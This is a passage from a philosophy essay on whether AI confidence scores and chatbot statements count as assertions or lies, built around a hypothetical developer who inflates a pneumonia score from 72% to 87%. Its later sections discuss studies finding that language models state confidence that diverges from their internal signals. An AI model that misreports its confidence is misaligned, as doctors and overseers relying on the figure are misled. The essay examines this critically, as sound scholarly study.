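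MacFarlane objects that people would then lose knowledge merely by thinking of a possibility under the wrong description. In his example, someone tells Crito that he doesn't know his lottery ticket probably lost, because it could easily have won. Crito can reply that he bought the ticket because he imagined winning so vividly, and that he knew all along it probably wouldn't win. MacFarlane recommends replacing safety at possible worlds with another condition that rules out luck.

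A natural way to rule out luck in a score is to require that the display would have shown a different number if the film had supported one. People expect much the same of an instrument. The faulty screen that always shows 72% fails this test. The invented developer's 87% passes because the score rises and falls with the film, but it still isn't knowledge, because the number is wrong.

### The truth norm and the single patient

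A less demanding rule is that one should assert something only if it is true. Matthew Weiner defends this truth norm partly because people properly make predictions that they don't know to be correct. The usual objection is that the norm rules out statements that are false only through bad luck. If someone says "I have a cat at home", unaware that thieves have just taken the cat, the remark seems proper but violates the norm. Worse, "I have no pets" would have satisfied the norm, even though the speaker would have believed it to be a lie.

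Defenders reply that a speaker who reasonably thinks they are following a rule can break it without blame. That seems right for some published claims about scores. A developer might report, after careful testing, that 87 in 100 labelled cases have pneumonia, and the figure might then fall when a hospital begins to see different patients. The claim would be false of that hospital, but the developer may have done nothing wrong in making it.

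The rule gives strange results for individual patients. If the display asserts the diagnosis, even a perfectly calibrated system breaks the truth norm in 13 of every 100 cases that it scores at 87%. If the display asserts a frequency, its truth doesn't depend on the patient's condition. When the true rate is 72%, "Pneumonia 87%" is false every time it appears, even for patients who have pneumonia.

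On Moss's account, nearly every score seems to break the truth norm once the diagnosis is known, because anyone who knows the diagnosis will call any score short of certainty false. Judged then, a careful 72% breaks the norm, while a reckless 100% satisfies it if the patient is ill.

MacFarlane's own version of the norm avoids this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it requires an assertion to be true as assessed from the situation in which the speaker makes it. A separate rule requires the speaker to retract the assertion if it later turns out to be untrue. So a doctor who says "72%" speaks properly if the film supports that figure, and should withdraw it when the laboratory result arrives. Saying "87%" on the same evidence would be improper from the start.

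### If assertion requires only weak belief

Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, argue that all these rules are too strict, and that people may assert things they don't know, aren't sure of, and even consider less than 50% likely. In one of their examples, Liam thinks it 55% likely that John will bring Indian food to dinner. When asked what John will bring, Liam says "He'll bring Indian", which seems fine. In another, Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets in a lottery and 1,500 colleagues hold one each. "It'll be Claire" seems a good answer to "Who will win?", though her chance is only 25%.

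They explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and information. "John will bring something" is safe but useless, while "He'll bring Indian" is riskier but tells the listener much more. Their rule is that a speaker should say the strongest thing she believes about the question at hand, where a belief need be little more than a best guess.

Mandelkern and Dorst also have an answer to Moore's sentences. A contestant on a quiz show admits to not knowing when the Seven Years' War began. Told to guess, the contestant says "The war started in 1760". Both remarks are fine, but "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did" is not. The knowledge norm can't explain the difference, because the contestant has already said "I don't know" and may still give the date. Mandelkern and Dorst suggest that speakers must act as if they were certain, but only while making the assertion. They admit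 that they can't say why such a rule should exist.

If they are right, even "Pneumonia 40%" could contain an assertion that the patient has pneumonia. A classifier that picks the most probable label does what Liam does. The number then conflicts with the assertion, because a speaker who has to act certain can't add in the same remark that there is a 60% chance of being wrong. But "The war started in 1760. I don't know if that's right" is acceptable, because the doubt comes in a separate remark. The label could likewise be a guess and the number a separate comment on how good the guess is, though nothing on the screen shows whether the two are separate.

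An explicit number may also show that the speaker is not making the guess. Mandelkern and Dorst find it odd to say "John will probably bring Indian, but I'm not saying that he'll bring Indian". The oddity disappears if the first clause is "It's more probable than not that John will bring Indian". "It's 87% likely to be pneumonia, but I'm not saying that it's pneumonia" sounds just as acceptable, so stating the probability doesn't seem to commit anyone to the diagnosis.

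Other philosophers would call Liam's remark a prediction or a guess and keep the word "assertion" for something stronger. Mandelkern and Dorst don't mind the change of word, but they ask for a way to distinguish assertions from predictions and guesses that doesn't simply stipulate different norms. Their subject is the communicative use of declarative sentences, which covers the chatbot's reply more easily than the bare label. Even so, their standard varies with the setting. A guess is acceptable on a quiz show but not under oath, and a diagnosis that leads to treatment probably calls for more than a guess.

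A weak norm also requires belief. It lowers the amount of evidence a speaker needs, but a machine with no beliefs would still fail to meet it. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) found that the language models it tested probably also take human speakers to assert only what they believe.

### Breaking a norm and not being subject to it

A score may still be an assertion even if nobody knows it to be right. On the view that a norm constitutes assertion, an act is an assertion if it is subject to the norm, whether or not it obeys it. Lies and careless claims are assertions that break the norm. Similarly, a chess player who moves a rook diagonally makes an illegal move, while a cat that knocks the rook diagonally does not, because the cat isn't playing.

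So neither the falsity of the inflated 87% nor the accuracy of an honest 72% settles whether anyone has asserted it. That depends on whether the score is subject to the right kind of norm. Doctors, hospitals and regulators hold scores to a standard of accuracy, but this doesn't make the scores assertions, since people also expect accuracy from thermometers, petrol pumps and clocks. If it did, a petrol pump's reading would be an assertion too.

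According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually require a constitutive norm of assertion to apply only to assertions, and to apply to them because they are assertions. A gauge's standard of accuracy fails both requirements. People expect accuracy of many things, and a gauge has to be accurate because people use it to measure something. If someone takes a thermometer out of a clinic and hangs it up as an ornament, its accuracy no longer matters.

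Unlike a norm of assertion, which applies to each assertion separately, calibration applies only to a whole set of scores. A norm of assertion also governs what people do, so a speaker who breaks it may deserve blame or have an excuse. A faulty gauge needs repair, and any blame goes to the people who made it or failed to check it. A norm of assertion might still bind somebody at the company that chose what the screen shows, but the accuracy standard alone doesn't establish that.

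There may be no norm specific to assertion. Some philosophers explain the same observations by saying that people who assert something represent themselves as knowing it. On this view, saying "Your ticket did not win" on the odds alone is wrong simply because it misleads the listener. Others think that general rules of cooperative conversation are enough to explain the observations. If either group is right, finding the norm that governs a score would not show whether the score is an assertion.

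### A rule designed for machines

In *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, Jülich (2026) proposes a new norm for machines without deciding whether they can assert anything. Under this norm, where health, liberty or public debate is at stake, an AI system should affirm or deny a claim only if it can produce a certificate, a record of the grounds for the claim that auditors can check and the public can challenge. Without one, the system must answer "Undetermined" and say what is missing.

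Jülich's standard is stricter than the knowledge norm in one respect, because a human speaker can know something without being able to show the grounds, while the machine must show them. People can usually call a journalist or an expert to account afterwards, but often nobody is clearly responsible for a machine's verdict, so the grounds have to be available when the verdict appears. A good track record doesn't replace them, because a statistical guarantee covers a class of outputs and may not support the particular claim. Saying "It is likely that..." doesn't help either if readers will take that as a verdict anyway.

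A confidence score can form part of a certificate. Suppose a hospital flags films that score 0.80 or more, and a film scores 0.82. If the checked margin of error runs from 0.78 to 0.86, the true value might lie on either side of the threshold, so the system would have to answer "Undetermined". If the margin runs from 0.81 to 0.83, the system could certify that the score has passed the threshold. Jülich separates such claims about the model from claims about the world, so this certificate would not yet entitle the system to say that the patient has pneumonia.

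Jülich also proves that if a system always answers yes or no and has a valid certificate for every answer, it amounts to a procedure that can settle every case it covers. Where no such procedure exists, a system has to leave some cases undetermined, issue verdicts without proper grounds, or stop covering the hard cases. Undetermined cases can delay decisions, and they may be more common among groups about whom the system has poor data.

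The rule is a proposal for designing systems, not a definition of assertion. A hospital system that ignored it would do the same thing as before, without a certificate. Some certificates would also fail to expose the hypothetical developer's inflation. An auditor could confirm that the software computed 0.94, added 1 and correctly converted the result to 87%. To reveal the inflation, the certificate would have to cover what the number is supposed to mean, for instance that 87 in 100 such films show pneumonia.

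## Sincerity and lying with a stated probability

A certificate could record how the software arrived at an 87% probability of pneumonia, but whether anyone lied depends on what someone believed. If asserting something means expressing a belief in it, a speaker who lacks that belief is insincere. This test is easy to apply to an unqualified statement, which the speaker either believes or doesn't, but harder to apply when a developer thinks pneumonia is likely and presents it as more likely than that.

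### Lying about what one half believes

Marsili, in *Lying and Certainty*, treats insincerity as a gap between the degree of belief a statement expresses and the degree the speaker holds. Suppose George, a political leader, tells a journalist that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. This expresses full belief, or a credence of 1. If George is certain that Iraq has none, he is lying. If his credence that it has them is 0.75, he is exaggerating how sure he is, but Marsili would not call that a lie. If his credence is 0.25, he seems to be lying, but the traditional definition fails to count this as a lie because George doesn't outright believe his statement is false.

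The philosopher Thomas Carson suggested two replacements. The stricter one says that liars think their statement is at least probably false. If "probably" means about 0.75, this excludes someone who thinks the statement is only 60% likely to be false. The looser one says that liars do not believe their statement is true, which also covers people who have no opinion and don't care. Marsili (2014), in *Lying as a scalar phenomenon*, gives the example of a politician who doesn't know what "LGBT" stands for and tells a journalist that LGBT rights are of central importance to the party. The looser replacement would count this bluff as a lie, but it doesn't seem to be one.

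Under Marsili's own condition, which falls between Carson's two, a speaker lies only if they think the statement is more likely false than true. A developer whose credence in pneumonia is 0.72 could therefore have the screen show a plain "Pneumonia" without lying.

### Overstating and understating

Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" express a degree of belief below 1, and so do percentages. Suppose George's credence that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction is 0.75. If he says "Certainly Iraq has weapons of mass destruction", he expresses a credence of 1, and if he says "perhaps" instead, he expresses about 0.5. Both are about 0.25 away from what he believes, but Marsili finds the overstatement more insincere. People hear "perhaps" as caution, and "certainly" as a claim to know more than George does. According to Marsili, this is because "certainly" strengthens a speaker's commitment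 to the claim, while "perhaps" weakens it, sometimes so much that the speaker asserts nothing and so cannot be lying.

By this reasoning, the hypothetical developer is more insincere if they show a score of 72% as 87% than if they show it as 57%, though both are off by 15 points. This comparison doesn't account for harm, and a doctor who reads 57% might send home a patient who needs antibiotics.

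Marsili says that the gap must be significant but doesn't say how large. In conversation a few points hardly matter, because few people could tell a credence of 0.85 from one of 0.87. But a computer stores its estimate to several decimal places, and the developer wrote a rule to raise it, so vagueness can't explain these 15 points.

### Which claim the developer disbelieves

To apply Marsili's condition, we need to know what "Pneumonia 87%" means. If it is the factual claim that 87 in 100 such films show pneumonia, the developer is almost certain it is false, because the true figure is 72. Showing the score is then a lie, if showing it is an assertion. The same holds for the chatbot's "I am 87% confident" if that sentence describes the system's credence and the developer believes that credence is 0.72.

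If the number instead expresses a credence, the only claim is the diagnosis. The developer thinks the diagnosis is 72% likely to be true, so showing 87% is not a lie under Marsili's condition. It is an exaggeration, like George's when his credence was 0.75.

Marsili discusses the same choice for words like "certainly" and thinks people mostly use them to express a credence. Otherwise, someone with a credence of 0.9 who said "It's certainly raining" would be insincere, because they would be falsely claiming to be certain. Marsili finds this counterintuitive. Exact numbers seem different. *Lying, more or less*, by Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer, describes a weatherman who believes there is a 70% chance of sun. If he announced a 50% chance, they say, he would be lying in the traditional sense, because he clearly doesn't believe what he says.

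Low scores are another problem for the view that the number only expresses a credence. Suppose the screen shows an honest "Pneumonia 40%". The developer thinks the patient probably doesn't have pneumonia, so if the display asserts that the patient has it, the honest score is a lie. Marsili could answer that 40%, like "perhaps", is too weak to assert pneumonia. But then a developer who showed 40% when the estimate was 5% would not be lying either, which is hard to accept.

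If having a credence of 0.72 just meant thinking that the evidence makes pneumonia 72% likely, expressing that credence would be much the same as making the factual claim. Anyone who expressed 0.87 while holding 0.72 would then be expressing a thought they took to be false. Lennertz's *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* defends this view of credence against counterexamples like this one. A doctor sees a test strip turn blue and remembers that blue means either a 95% or a 5% chance of infection, but not which. The doctor might reasonably have a credence of 0.5 while being sure that the evidence doesn't support 50%.

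### Krauss's condition: leaving the listener worse off

Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, bases an account of lying on what makes it wrong. People act on their credences, and they tend not to get what they want when those credences are inaccurate. A liar exposes a trusting listener to that risk. Krauss therefore proposes that speakers lie only if they expect that trusting the statement would make a listener's credence in it less accurate. Speakers judge accuracy by their own credence, since it would be irrational to hold one credence while expecting a different one to be more accurate.

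Krauss objects to Marsili's condition with a case in which a speaker whose credence in a claim is 0.51 states it without qualification to a listener whose credence is 0.5, and the listener's credence rises to 0.8. Under Marsili's condition this is not a lie, because the speaker thinks the claim slightly more likely true than false. But the speaker expects the statement to make the listener's credence much less accurate, and Krauss thinks that is what makes liars blameworthy.

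Krauss leaves open how to measure accuracy. A common choice is squared error. A credence of x in pneumonia has an error of (1 − x)² if the patient has it and x² if not. The developer thinks pneumonia 72% likely, so by the developer's lights the expected error is

0.72(1 − x)² + 0.28x² = (x − 0.72)² + 0.2016.

The last term is the same for every x, so all that matters is how far the credence is from 0.72. If a doctor starts with a credence of r and adopts the displayed figure, the expected harm is

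(0.87 − 0.72)² − (r − 0.72)².

For a doctor who starts at 0.50, the harm is 0.0225 − 0.0484 = −0.0259. The developer therefore expects the inflated score to leave this doctor better informed, so under Krauss's condition it is not a lie. For a doctor who starts at 0.70, the harm is 0.0225 − 0.0004 = +0.0221, which meets the condition. The harm is positive for any starting credence between 0.57 and 0.87, so the developer could be lying to one doctor and not to another who reads the same screen.

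The developer expects doctors to discount the score. Suppose they move six-tenths of the way from their own credence to the displayed one. A doctor who starts at 0.50 ends up at about 0.72 if the screen shows 87%, but only at 0.63 if it shows 72%, so the inflation works as intended for this doctor. But a doctor who starts at 0.70 and sees 87% ends up at 0.80, further from 0.72 than before. Inflating the score by the same amount for everyone therefore misleads the doctors who were already about right.

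Krauss discusses a speaker with a similarly charitable motive. The speaker's credence in a claim is 0.6 and her listener's is 0.9, so she says the claim is false to bring the listener closer to 0.6. Under Krauss's condition, this is not a lie. Krauss thinks most people would agree and, if they don't, accepts the verdict as a drawback of the view.

These calculations measure the doctor's credence in pneumonia, but Krauss's condition concerns whatever the speaker asserts. If the assertion is that 87 in 100 such films show pneumonia, a doctor who trusts the display becomes more confident in a claim the developer believes is false. The display then meets the condition regardless of how likely the doctor thought pneumonia was, unless the doctor was already sure of the claim about frequency.

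### Benton's objections and Marsili's reply

Benton (2018), in *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence*, argues that Krauss's condition has a problem when the listener is already wrong. Suppose a speaker is certain that something is true but tells a listener that it is false, and the listener is already certain that it is false. The speaker is plainly lying, but Krauss's condition doesn't count this as a lie because the listener's credence can't get any worse. If the listener had been only 90% certain, the statement could have made their credence slightly worse and met the condition. Such a small difference in the listener's certainty shouldn't decide whether the speaker is lying.

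A doctor who already thinks pneumonia is 87% likely may likewise see 87% on the screen and not change that estimate. The expected harm is zero, so the developer has not lied to this doctor, although an honest score of 72% would have corrected the mistake.

Benton also describes a truthful speaker who meets Krauss's condition. Speaker and listener both have a credence of 0.8 in a claim, and the speaker states it without qualification, expecting the listener to become slightly more confident and therefore less accurate. Krauss's condition is only necessary for lying, so Krauss needn't call this a lie. But on Krauss's explanation of blame, the speaker is as blameworthy as a liar who expects to do the same damage.

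In *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, Marsili replies that defining lying and explaining what is wrong with it are separate tasks, and that the explanation depends on getting the definition right. If all lies are wrong for the same reason, and Benton's first speaker lies without expecting to do harm, then expected harm can't be the reason. Marsili finds people's intuitions about the speaker with a credence of 0.51 too uncertain to settle anything. Marsili holds that lies are wrong because they break a norm of sincerity, and that they break it more seriously the surer the speaker is that the statement is false. Marsili adds that most lies are also attempts to deceive, and that such attempts are worse the more harm the speaker expects.

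This two-part view fits the developer's case better than Krauss's condition alone. Any insincerity in showing 87% instead of 72% is the same for every doctor, but the expected harm varies, and some doctors can be expected to benefit. A good motive can reduce the harm without making it any more sincere to show 87%.

### Lying by degrees

In *Gradual Lies*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, Jung proposes that lying comes in degrees, and that the degree of a lie is the degree of the assertion minus the degree of the belief. "I swear" raises the degree of assertion and "I think" lowers it. Jung also objects that Krauss's condition excludes bald-faced lies, which fool nobody and so leave the listener no worse off.

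If showing 87% counts as asserting pneumonia to degree 0.87, the inflated display is a lie of degree 0.15. But if a doctor with a credence of 0.72 says "It's pneumonia" at full strength, that is a lie of degree 0.28, nearly twice as much. Most people would probably judge the inflated display to be the worse lie. They don't expect a doctor who says "It's pneumonia" to be certain, but they do expect someone to have worked out a figure like 87%. A small gap matters more when the speaker has given an exact number, and Jung's subtraction doesn't capture that.

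### Simulated liars

Trpin and colleagues used computer simulations to compare the damage done by outright and partial lies. A magician picks one of 11 coins, whose chances of landing heads run from 0 to 100% in steps of 10, and tosses it 500 times. Before each toss the magician predicts the result. The player tries to work out which coin it is, using Bayes' rule to learn from both the predictions and the tosses. The player's trust in the magician is

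trust = (correct predictions + 1) / (all predictions + 2).

It starts at 0.5, where the player ignores the predictions. If it falls close to 0, the player takes each prediction to mean its opposite.

The simulated magician lied in one of three ways: by always naming the less likely side, by tossing the coin in secret and naming the opposite of the result, or by foreseeing the real toss and naming the opposite. Trpin and colleagues also varied how often the magician lied, from never to always in 11 steps. They ran each combination 1,000 times, for a total of 363,000 simulations.

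Outright lies did little damage. When a coin always landed heads and the magician kept saying tails, the player soon caught on and reversed the predictions. Predictions about a fair coin were right half the time, so the player learned to ignore them. The most damaging lies were those the magician was about 60% to 90% sure were false, because they came true often enough to confuse the player. In 19% of the simulations where the magician lied by naming the less likely side, the player never gave the right coin even a 50% probability. Players who ignored the magician always reached 95% for the right coin, but those who listened and got the right answer often got there sooner.

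Sincere predictions did almost as much damage as partial lies. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a magician who always says heads is right 70% of the time, and one who always says tails is right 30%. Once the player's trust in each magician settles at these rates, the player learns the same thing from both. The player's mistake is to treat every prediction as new evidence when the magician is only repeating what he knew from the start. With the 70% coin, this draws the player towards the 80% coin. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues made a related mistake with the AI's number.

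The simulated magician made flat predictions, without percentages. The player also learned the truth after every toss, whereas a doctor may never find out. The inflated score does resemble a partial lie in that "Pneumonia" is right for most patients who receive that diagnosis, so individual cases will not expose the developer. Trpin and colleagues conclude that people should flatly assert only what they are highly confident of. Giving a probability is an obvious alternative for less certain claims, but it helps only if the probability is honest.

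### Whether a model has a credence to misreport

If "87%" is a claim about frequency, the developer's beliefs alone can make it insincere. If it expresses a credence, it is insincere only if somebody holds a different credence, such as 0.72, that this patient has pneumonia. Nobody at the company has seen the patient's X-ray, so the obvious candidate is the system itself.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, defend three claims about such credences. One is that researchers who say a model is 75% confident mean it literally. These researchers attribute confidence in claims, such as that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, so they are not just describing how likely the model is to produce a certain word. They also want more than useful numbers, since many of them want to make models honest and recognise that a model could give calibrated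 answers merely by imitating a well-calibrated person.

Keeling and Street also claim that language models plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. They use "credence" to mean a state that helps cause behaviour, as a person's credence does. A model's own reports are weak evidence because it was trained to write as people do. Probes, which are small programs trained to read a model's internal activity, provide better evidence. They can classify statements the model is processing as true or false with better than chance accuracy. The model therefore holds information about truth, but it might not hold it as a belief. A probe would also work if the model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth. A state that distinguishes true statements from false ones also need not come in degrees, so it might not be a credence.

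Finally, Keeling and Street claim that even if models have credences, the usual ways of measuring them may not work. The simplest way is to ask the model, but a model generates words partly at random, so it might have given a different figure. They conclude that one answer can't directly reveal a credence. This objection is limited, because an answer that varies can still be evidence of a credence, just as a bathroom scale that varies by half a kilo is still evidence of someone's weight.

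Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times and count the answers. But the counts depend on a setting called temperature, which divides the raw numbers before softmax and so makes the model's choices more or less predictable. In the invented hospital's system, the same arithmetic turns a raw number of 0.94 into 72% at a temperature of 1, 62% at 2 and 87% at 0.5. Halving the temperature would have the same effect on this film as the developer's rule, and nobody would say that it made the system more convinced. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature at which the model was trained, typically 1, but they still see no established reason why the counts should match a credence.

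The other method uses the probability of the word "Yes". This is difficult because the model assigns probabilities to words, while a credence is about a claim. "Sure" and "absolutely" also mean yes, so researchers would have to add their probabilities too. Dividing by the total for yes and no, as in the earlier formula for "True" and "False", removes irrelevant words such as "triangle". But it also leaves out "probably" and "unsure", and it is unclear how to combine a 70% chance of answering "Yes" with a 12% chance of answering "probably". Rewording the question without changing its meaning can also change the result.

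People's credences are hard to measure as well. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica (2026) recounts how a speaker, challenged for talking about a model's "beliefs", replied that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or that they are consistent. Keeling and Street, with two other philosophers, have themselves since criticised attempts to debunk the idea that language models have minds (Grzankowski et al., *Deflating Deflationism*, 2025).

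*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a proposal by Herrmann and Levinstein that a state should count as a belief only if it meets standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Models do badly on coherence. The same paper cites Freedman and Toni's finding that models' reported credences break basic laws of probability. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that irrelevant evidence lowered models' confidence, although by Bayes' rule it should make no difference. In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), Hofweber, Hase and colleagues ask whether coherence norms apply to language models at all. Incoherence alone doesn't show that models lack credences, since people's degrees of belief are often incoherent too.

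### Confidence that affects behaviour

There is better evidence that models act on their confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured its confidence from the probabilities of its answers. They then asked the same questions with the option of not answering. The model's earlier confidence was a much better predictor of whether it would decline than the difficulty of the question was. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or decline.

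They also found a pattern in the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B, that distinguished high confidence from low, and added or subtracted that pattern as the model worked. The model declined 66.5% of the questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. This is the kind of causal role that Keeling and Street require of a credence.

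The pattern that Kumaran and colleagues changed is less clearly a belief about being right. They found it by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred answering to declining with questions where its preference was weak, so it could partly be a readiness to answer. To get calibrated figures from GPT-4o, they also had to divide its raw numbers by a temperature of 4.1, chosen to fit its record. The confidence they measured did affect what the model did next, but the exact percentage depended on their correction.

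### What models say and what probes find

Several studies from 2026 compare the confidence a model states with what researchers can read from its internal activity. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast events. When it stated about 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time. On average, its stated confidence differed from its success rate by 9.3 percentage points, compared with 4.4 points for estimates from a probe of its internal activity.

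Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three families of models and found, as mentioned earlier, that the internal signals for accuracy and for stated confidence are unrelated. By adding or subtracting a pattern of activity, they also raised Mistral-7B's average stated confidence on a set of mathematics problems from 65% to 99% or lowered it to 23%. The model only rated its confidence in this test and did not solve the problems, so the change in the number reflected no change in its ability.

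*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes a similar gap in small models. Probes could partly separate right answers from wrong ones on questions where stated confidence was little better than chance. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) argues that stated confidence in the models it covers is a yes-or-no check on whether an answer looks plausible, not a measure of how well the reasoning went.

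Miao and Ungar describe the gap as a failure to read out what the model already "knows". If so, a model that reports 93% when its internal signal is nearer 70% is overstating its own credence. But researchers train these probes on whether answers turned out right, so a probe estimates how likely the model is to be right, which may differ from how confident the model is. A doctor's longtime colleague might predict the doctor's mistakes from small signs of hesitation. The colleague's estimate could be more accurate than the doctor's own without being what the doctor secretly believes.

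The forecasting results fit this more modest explanation. The model's stated confidence ranked right forecasts above wrong ones as well as the probe did, and only its scale was off. A correction fitted to past results could fix much of the scale error without revealing any hidden belief. The stated probability was also connected to the model's internal activity. When Sarfati and colleagues removed a news article from the model's material or added a misleading one, the probe's estimate and the stated probability moved in the same direction in 84% of cases.

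Even if a model's stated confidence really differs from its credence, the model might not be lying. Marsili requires liars to be aware that they are being insincere, which excludes people who are mistaken about their own beliefs. A model that states 93% because its internal signal doesn't affect its output would be more like those people than like a liar. The hospital's chatbot differs because the developer knows that the estimate is 72% and deliberately made the system output 87%.

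## What showing a number commits someone to

Whether the invented developer lied depends on what people at the company believed, which outsiders can rarely check. Commitment accounts of assertion concern what a speaker owes others afterwards, such as reasons if asked and a retraction if the claim proves false. A company could owe these things for a score regardless of what anyone there believed.

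### Penalties and reasons

The American philosopher C. S. Peirce compared asserting to signing a contract. In Peirce's view, anyone who asserts something false faces social penalties, unless they have a good excuse. In Robert Brandom's account, people who assert something must, if challenged, give reasons that show they were entitled to say it. They also license others to repeat the claim and refer any challenger back to them. Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, compares the two approaches and finds Brandom's easier to defend.

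Ball argues in *Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory* that people can take assertions back only because assertions create commitments. A doctor who retracts Monday's diagnosis on Friday cannot undo having given it. The retraction must end something that has lasted since Monday, which Ball takes to be the commitment. The doctor remains answerable for the days in between.

Ball doubts that a speaker always owes reasons. Someone who says they can see a goldfinch in the yard may have no further reason to offer, yet they needn't take it back. Ball also thinks Brandom is too generous to people who repeat what they hear. Someone who passes on a lie in good faith has an excuse, but has still asserted something false. A translator who puts the same lie into another language needs no excuse, having asserted nothing. A doctor who tells a patient "It's 87% likely" resembles the person who repeats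 the lie, while one who says "The screen shows 87%" is closer to the translator.

### Marsili's definition

Marsili's *The definition of assertion* combines Peirce's idea with Brandom's. The speaker takes on accountability, which means that others may criticise them if the claim is false, and discursive responsibility, which means that they have to show that it is true if someone legitimately challenges it.

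A speaker can be open to blame for saying something false without having to give reasons for it, and vice versa. Suppose someone at a work dinner says of two absent colleagues, "I bet that they are in bed together right at this moment." If asked "How do you know?", the speaker can answer that it was only a guess. But if the speaker knew that one colleague was working late and the other had never been invited, the others at the table can blame the speaker for spreading a falsehood. In a debating competition, someone who has to argue for eating children owes the audience arguments, but nobody can blame them for the thesis being false.

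Marsili's full definition says that a speaker asserts a proposition p if and only if the speaker

1. utters an expression with the content p,
2. thereby presents p as true, and
3. thereby takes on both kinds of responsibility for p.

The first condition excludes what a speaker merely implies. The second answers an objection from Peter Pagin. Someone might say, "I hereby commit myself to the following proposition: Socrates never existed." This speaker accepts the responsibilities but doesn't seem to have claimed that Socrates never existed. They could add, without contradiction, that he did exist. Marsili therefore requires the speaker to present the proposition as true, that is, to perform an act that is correct only if the world is as the proposition describes it.

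This condition matters for software contracts. A developer might agree to compensate hospitals whenever its scores are inaccurate. The developer would then be answerable for the scores without claiming that any of them is right, just as an insurer who covers a house against fire doesn't claim that it won't burn down.

Pagin has also asked how ordinary remarks could create such responsibilities when speakers never agreed to any rules. Sguario (2025), in *Assertion as a Normative Act*, answers that people who share an interest in accurate information settle into a stable pattern of cooperation, which entitles listeners to expect certain things of speakers. Makers and users of confidence scores have hardly settled into such a pattern. Some makers offer scores as frequencies and others only as ranks, so doctors have no common practice for judging what they are entitled to expect of a maker.

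### Challenging, defending and withdrawing "87%"

The developer's published claim easily meets Marsili's three conditions. It is a sentence, it presents a statistic as true, and a hospital that asks for evidence will not accept "It was only a guess". To defend the claim, the developer would need a set of labelled cases in which about 87 in 100 patients turned out to have pneumonia. In this invented example, it would find 72 in 100. It would then have to correct its documentation and tell its customers, and it would still be answerable for what hospitals did before the correction.

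The doctor can ask the chatbot "Is that true?", and it might reply by pointing to a shadow in the left lung. The shadow supports the diagnosis but doesn't explain why the figure is 87 and not 72. To defend the number, the chatbot would have to cite the system's record or, if the sentence reports the system's own confidence, its underlying estimate, and both give 72%. The chatbot might then reply "I withdraw that", but the developer's rule would still be in place, and the next doctor to ask about the film would get 87% again. A person who behaved like this would not have withdrawn anything. It is also unclear who would bear the consequences, and Schlangen (2025), in *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, holds that nothing counts as a commitment if breaking it cannot have consequences.

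No one can question a bare label and get a reply, but the label may still be an assertion. Marsili discusses people who post anonymously online. Readers may have no way to find these people but would be entitled to blame them if they found them, and Marsili thinks that is enough for commitment. A doctor who doubts "Pneumonia 87%" can at least find the company behind the label.

It is less clear what the doctor is entitled to demand. Nobody at the company has seen the film, so the company can offer at most a study of many other films. Similarly, a parent can ask a thermometer's maker for evidence that it works, but can't expect the maker to show that this child has a temperature of 39°C. The company therefore seems committed to a general claim about its scores. If the label means a frequency, it expresses that general claim, and a study can defend it. If the label means something about this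 patient alone, nobody seems to owe the doctor a defence of it, and Marsili's third condition fails.

It is also unclear what would count as withdrawing the label. If the developer removes the rule and the screen then shows 72% for the same film, that looks like a new reading, as when a thermometer shows 39°C and then 38°C. A letter telling hospitals to disregard last month's scores looks more like a retraction, but manufacturers send similar letters about faulty thermometers.

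### Asserting without a sentence

Marsili's definition covers fragments of sentences, so the label's lack of a verb doesn't stop it from being an assertion. Some philosophers also allow assertions without any words. A nod can answer "Is it pneumonia?", because the question supplies the content. An Oxford University Press blog post (2019) argues that the newspaper *The Mirror* lied to its readers with photographs, since people can use photographs to commit themselves to things they believe to be false. Viebahn and Wiegmann (2023), in *An empirical perspective on pictorial lies*, asked 623 people about insincere uses of words and pictures, and found that the everyday use of "lie" extends to pictures. But not all philosophers accept that people can lie without words. *Lying and commitment*, a study of pointing gestures, quotes Andreas Stokke's view that pointing someone in the wrong direction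 is deception but not lying.

Lewerentz and Viebahn argue in *Truth and directness in pictorial assertion* that people can also use an accurate picture to assert something false, because they can use it to say something about a subject other than the one it shows. Something similar could happen with a score. If a technician takes an accurate 72% calculated from last month's film and puts it beside today's, the number may be badly wrong for the new film.

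Graphs are a closer comparison, because they also present numbers in a chosen format. Dethier argues in *How do you Assert a Graph?* that scientists who present a graph commit themselves to more than the position of each point. They are also responsible for choices such as the scale, although a scale is neither true nor false. For example, a temperature graph with an upside-down vertical axis makes global warming look like cooling, even though every point is plotted correctly.

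On Dethier's account, someone who presents the scores to doctors is responsible for how the scores are displayed as well as how they rank the films, even if the developer says that they are only ranks. Read as ranks, the 87% is as accurate as the 72%, because adding 1 to the raw number keeps the films in order. But the developer also chose to show the ranks as percentages and to move them up the scale, knowing how doctors would interpret them.

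The developer might reply that Dethier allows some distortions. A smoothed temperature curve passes through points that match no real measurement, yet it can be honest if it shows the trend the audience cares about. The inflated score is meant to help doctors in a similar way, by bringing their estimates closer to 72%. However, Dethier rejects a graph with about 60 of its roughly 2,100 points moved down to make recent warming look milder, even though it plots far more points correctly than the smoothed curve does. The inflated score is more like that graph, because the doctor needs to know how likely pneumonia is, and the developer changed the number that is supposed to show this.

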